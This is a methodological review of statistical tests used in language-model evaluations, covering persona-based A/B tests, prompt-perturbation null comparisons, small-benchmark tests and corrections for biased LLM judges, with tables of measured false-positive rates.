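Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, applied the check to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They wrote 100 system prompts, each describing an invented shopper (a persona) by age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. The model read a customer's statement about wanting to buy shoes, then answered yes or no to whether the persona would be interested in the product. They used 50 paraphrases of a statement about sneakers and 25 of one about boots. Each of ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families answered every paraphrase 20 times per persona, for 1.5 million requests in total.

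Helm and Priebe created a comparison with no effect by splitting the 50 sneaker paraphrases in half and treating the halves as competing messages. Both halves are about sneakers, so any reported preference for one product is false. For each model and design, they drew 200 random samples of personas and paraphrases and counted the significant results.

They compared two main tests. The sign test calculates each persona's average difference between the two messages, then checks whether the number of personas who prefer the first message is far from half. Helm and Priebe's own test averages over personas first. Let $\bar Y^A_{ij}$ and $\bar Y^B_{ij}$ be the shares of yes answers from persona $i$ to paraphrase $j$ of each message. With $N$ personas and $M$ paraphrases per message,

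$$\hat d_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\bar Y^A_{ij}-\bar Y^B_{ij}\bigr), \qquad T=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat d_j,$$

and the test builds its null distribution by flipping the signs of the $\hat d_j$. These are the measured false-positive rates with ten paraphrases per message and five answers to each:

| Model | Sign test, 10 personas | Flips by paraphrase, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | Flips by paraphrase, 50 personas |
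|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 21% | 5% | 56% | 5% |
| Mistral 8B | 20% | 8% | 56% | 8% |
| Mistral 14B | 24% | 6% | 59% | 5% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 4% | 53% | 7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 3% | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 1% | 31% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 2% | 71% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32% | 5% | 71% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% | 3% | 60% | 4% |

With 50 personas, the sign test gave a false positive more than half the time for eight of the ten models. Qwen3 0.6B always answered yes, so neither test could detect a difference. The rates for flips by paraphrase are compatible with 5% or lower. But the 200 samples for each model all come from the same 50 paraphrases and 100 personas, so the rates could vary more with new data than the Monte Carlo error suggests.

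The sign test produces too many false positives because a sentence that makes the shoes sound appealing does so for many personas at once. If the differences for any two personas had a correlation of about one third, the test would reject in roughly 60% of samples with 50 personas and 24% with ten, close to the rates observed for most of the models. Adding personas increases the false-positive rate because the test then measures the appeal of those particular sentences more precisely.

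The sign test is a permutation test that uses only the sign of each persona's difference and randomly flips those signs to get its null distribution. The experiment therefore compares two units of analysis, personas and paraphrases, and doesn't show that permutation tests are better than standard ones.

The sign test's rejections may also be correct for a narrower claim, that shoppers like these respond better to one set of ten sentences than to the other. Similarly, a team that tests two sets of wordings for the same instruction in a safety prompt could correctly find, using a test that flips signs by request, that one set lowers compliance more. This would not show that the two sets contain different instructions.

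Flipping by paraphrase treats the personas as fixed. This experiment could not reveal any resulting problem because it compared sneakers with sneakers, which gave personas no preference to differ on. But personas may differ in how much they like boots. Even if the average preference across all possible personas were zero, ten randomly chosen personas might prefer boots on average, and the test could detect that preference. A claim about new personas and new paraphrases needs a method that allows for variation in both, such as a regression with crossed random effects.

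### Paraphrase effects that cancel

Helm and Priebe also state a theorem that the sign test always rejects too often when personas share paraphrase effects. Their statistical model, as printed, does not support it. The model works with the logit of a probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p^A_{ij})=\mathrm{logit}(p_i)+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p^B_{ij})=\mathrm{logit}(p_i)+\beta_1+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

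Here $p_i$ is the persona's general tendency to say yes, $u_j$ is a paraphrase effect shared by all personas, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an effect specific to one persona and paraphrase, and $\beta_1$ is the difference between the messages.

Under the null hypothesis, $\beta_1=0$ and the two lines are identical, so the two probabilities are equal for every persona and paraphrase. Only random variation in individual answers can then produce a difference. This variation is independent between personas, so the sign test is valid however large $u_j$ is. The proof of the theorem correctly states that $u_j$ makes different personas' answers correlated, but it does not account for the fact that subtracting one message from the other removes $u_j$.

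Giving each message its own paraphrase effects, $u^A_j$ and $u^B_j$, corrects the model. The difference between them remains after subtraction and affects all personas, so the sign test fails, as the theorem states. Flipping signs by paraphrase stays valid because swapping $u^A_j$ and $u^B_j$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This version also fits the experiment, in which the two halves contained different sentences. The sign test also fails in Helm and Priebe's simulations, which can't happen under the printed model, so their code probably used separate effects. The mistake in the printed model doesn't affect the rates measured on real answers.

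### Rejections that five paraphrases should not allow

A second problem affects some of the measured rates. With only five signs to flip, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so an exact test can never reject at the 5% level. Yet for designs with five paraphrases, Helm and Priebe report false-positive rates of 1% to 7% for the nine models that did not always answer yes, and report that the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of samples.

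The paper describes the test as mildly conservative with ten personas because five paraphrases give coarse p-values. It doesn't explain how the test could reject the null hypothesis at all. According to a related theorem, the test's power approaches 100% as personas are added, for any number of paraphrases. This is false at the 5% level for five or fewer paraphrases.

One possible cause is that their algorithm draws sign patterns at random and reports $b/m$, without counting the observed labelling as one of the draws. When all five differences have the same sign, the estimated p-value is 0.0625 on average but can fall to 0.05 or below by chance. This happens about 40% of the time with 100 draws and about 6% of the time with 1,000. Unless they used far fewer than 100 draws, this can't explain a power of 67%.

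Missed ties are a more likely explanation. If the software failed to count relabelled averages equal to the observed one, the p-value would be zero whenever all five differences had the same sign. That happens in 6.25% of samples with no effect and far more often when the effect is large. The printed algorithm does count ties, but rounding can make equal averages differ slightly. The paper doesn't give the number of draws or name a code repository, so the cause remains unknown. With ten paraphrases, as in the table above, a correct test can reject the null hypothesis.

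An analyst with only five paraphrases per message can also shuffle the message labels among all ten paraphrases. The pairing is arbitrary, since nothing links the first sneaker paraphrase in one half to the first in the other. Shuffling this way gives 252 possible divisions and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.008.

For the same number of requests, writing more paraphrases is still better than collecting more answers to each. With 50 personas, Mistral 14B's preference was significant in every sample with 20 paraphrases and five answers to each, but in only 49% of samples with five paraphrases and 20 answers to each, when that figure should have been zero.

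### Clustering by paraphrase

A standard error clustered by paraphrase would also address the shared effects. Helm and Priebe did not test one, but its false-positive rate can be calculated if the paraphrase averages $\hat d_j$ are independent and normally distributed. If the test uses a normal curve, the rate is about 15% for five paraphrases (the same as for five models), 10% for ten and 7% for 25. The usual corrections for few clusters bring all three to 5%. Even without them, clustering by paraphrase would give false positives much less often than the sign test did with 50 personas, so choosing the right unit matters more here than choosing between a formula and a permutation test.

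### Shuffled labels and changed prompts

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, checked one method on two kinds of data with no effect and got very different results. They compared 15 open models on a multiple-choice science benchmark, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks, with 2,365 questions in each. Every model answered every question under 16 prompts, which combined four instruction wordings with four answer-option orders. The models did this once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two.

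Li and Ni averaged each model's scores over the 16 prompts and calculated confidence intervals for the gaps between all pairs of models. They widened the intervals using the distribution of the largest statistic, so that the chance of any false finding on a benchmark should be 5%. To check this, they shuffled the model labels within each question and repeated the analysis 200 times per benchmark. At least one pair of models appeared to differ in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffled data sets for each benchmark, and in 49 of 800 overall. With a Monte Carlo error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points per benchmark, these rates are compatible with 5%. In a separate simulation of 2,000 benchmarks, the rate was 4.3%.

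Shuffling labels within a question keeps the correlation between models, makes the questions independent of one another, and keeps the prompts the same for every model. The result therefore shows that the method handles the sampling of independent questions and the correlation between comparisons, but not whether it handles a change of prompts.

To get data with no effect, Li and Ni compared each model's scores on eight of the 16 prompts with the same model's scores on the other eight. A comparison that averaged the results with and without solved examples produced a false winner in 18.7% of the splits, with rates from 11.5% to 30.5% across benchmarks. More questions would not have lowered this rate, because the prompts had shifted the scores on many questions together.

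Li and Ni recommend a stricter rule, under which a model wins only if it is significantly ahead both with and without examples. This rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of splits. That is below the nominal 5%, but the rule errs only when both tests give false positives in the same direction. If the errors in the two settings were independent and each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. Li and Ni treat the self-comparison as a stress test outside their guarantee, which covers only models that answer under the same prompts.

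Keeping the two settings apart made sense because the ranking of two models can reverse between them. On the science benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without examples in the prompt and 16.6 points lower with them. Rankings reversed like this for 16 of the 270 pairs, and the averaged comparison gave a single winner for 15 of those. A safety intervention could likewise help in one prompt format and do harm in another.

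Teams can follow the advice to use identical prompts when they test fine-tuning or activation steering, but only partly when they test a system prompt, because that intervention itself changes the wording. A test of a system prompt therefore has to treat wordings as units.

### Small samples

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes evalstats, a Python package that chooses a test automatically, and the simulations on which its choices are based. The simulations covered yes/no scores, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5, mostly on benchmarks with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo ran each paired test 300 times for every combination of sample size and score distribution.

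On simulated yes/no scores, the exact McNemar's test had a false-positive rate of only 1.0%, rising from 0.3% with 20 items to 1.8% with 100. Few answers change on a small benchmark, and the possible p-values are far apart. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the invented example, with $X$ again the number of changes to refusal, it gives

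$$2P(X\ge 36)-P(X=36)=0.0078-0.0023=0.0055.$$

This version lacks the exact guarantee but uses the data better. Its average false-positive rate was 1.9% on simulated scores and 3.2% on real ones.

The paired t-test had a false-positive rate close to 5% for both continuous scores (4.9%) and ratings (4.7%). The ordinary bootstrap's rate was too high, at 6.6% for continuous scores and 5.7% for ratings. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. A Bayesian test for yes/no scores became less reliable as the benchmark grew, with its false-positive rate rising from 2.1% for 20 items to 9.4% for 100.

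Averages can hide serious failures, so Arawjo also reports the highest false-positive rate for any combination of settings. With 300 runs per combination, the highest of a hundred rates would be about 8% or 9% by chance, even if every test were perfect. The paired t-test's worst rate on yes/no scores, 8.3%, is therefore no cause for concern. The Bayesian test's worst rates, 19% on simulated data and 31% on real data, are much too high to be due to chance.

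Some of the real data came from a public dataset of benchmark results, and the rest came from nine benchmarks that Arawjo ran on six models. To remove any effect, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item. This makes each score difference equally likely to be positive or negative, which is exactly what the sign-flip test assumes, so the test can't reject too often on such data if the code is correct. The swaps also remove any correlation between items. The simulated items were independent as well, so none of these rates apply to a benchmark with groups of paraphrases.

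Arawjo also found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, a stepwise version of the largest-statistic method for many comparisons, worked well with 30 or more items but produced at least one false positive 7.8% of the time on real yes/no data with ten items. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a simpler correction of the individual p-values, if any version of the model has fewer than five answers of the rarer kind. This matters for safety benchmarks, where harmful answers may be rare. The rule would apply to a model that complies with only three requests, however many requests the benchmark contains.

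### Biased judges

Arawjo's largest false-positive rates came from language-model judges. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers shorter and the judge prefers long answers, the scores will change even if the quality doesn't. This shift would count as an effect of the intervention in every paired test, and a larger benchmark would make it more statistically significant.

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still lead to frequent false positives. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false positives about 37% of the time.

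The same problem appeared with real essays. Six language models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. These scores differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), but trained human raters' scores for the same essays did not ($p = 0.47$). On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the models and the human raters was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

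The remedy in evalstats is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses human labels on a random sample of items to estimate the judge's bias. For a paired comparison, let $f_i$ be the difference between the judge's scores for the two versions on item $i$, and $y_i$ the same difference in human scores. In its simplest form, with $n$ of the $N$ items labelled by humans, the corrected estimate is

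$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}(y_i-f_i).$$

The second term estimates how far the judge's average difference is from the human one. Its uncertainty must enter the standard error, so subtracting the estimated bias and then running an ordinary test would still give p-values that are too small. (evalstats also gives the judge less weight when it tracks the humans poorly.)

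Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, and the corrected test found a difference between topics in 5.0% of the draws. This only approximates a false-positive rate, because every draw came from the same set of essays and the topics' true averages differed slightly. In simulations with various kinds of judge bias, the corrected tests' false-positive rates stayed close to 5% as long as the labelled items were a random sample.

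The correction limits how much a cheap judge can contribute. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores, the effective number of human labels is about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}.$$

With 30 human labels among 300 items and $\rho^2=0.4$, the estimate is as precise as one from 47 human labels alone. The judge's scores on the other 270 items therefore add only as much precision as 17 more human labels would.

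### Measured rates compared

All these rates are for a nominal 5% level. "Independent items" means that the test allows for shared difficulty within an item but not for correlation between items.

| Method | Dependence or bias it handles | Data with no effect | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test by persona, 50 personas | Repeated answers from one persona | Ten paraphrases against ten others for the same message (Helm and Priebe) | 31–71%, excluding the model that always said yes |
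| Sign flips by paraphrase, 50 personas | Shifts that a paraphrase causes in all personas | The same | 2–8%, with the same exclusion |
| Joint intervals for all pairs of models | Independent items and correlation between comparisons | Model labels shuffled within questions (Li and Ni) | 5.0–7.0% for at least one false finding |
| Comparison averaged over two settings | Independent items, but not a change of prompts | A model against itself under different prompts (Li and Ni) | 18.7% |
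| Exact McNemar's test | Independent items | Simulated yes/no scores (Arawjo) | 1.0% |
| McNemar's test, mid-p version | Independent items | The same | 1.9% |
| Paired t-test | Independent items | Simulated continuous scores (Arawjo) | 4.9% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Independent items | The same | 6.6% |
| Test on uncorrected judge scores | Sampling error, but not the judge's bias | Simulated yes/no scores from a biased judge, kappa 0.81 (Arawjo) | About 37% |
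| Test corrected with human labels | The judge's bias, if the labelled items are a random sample | Essays with nearly equal human scores (Arawjo) | 5.0% |
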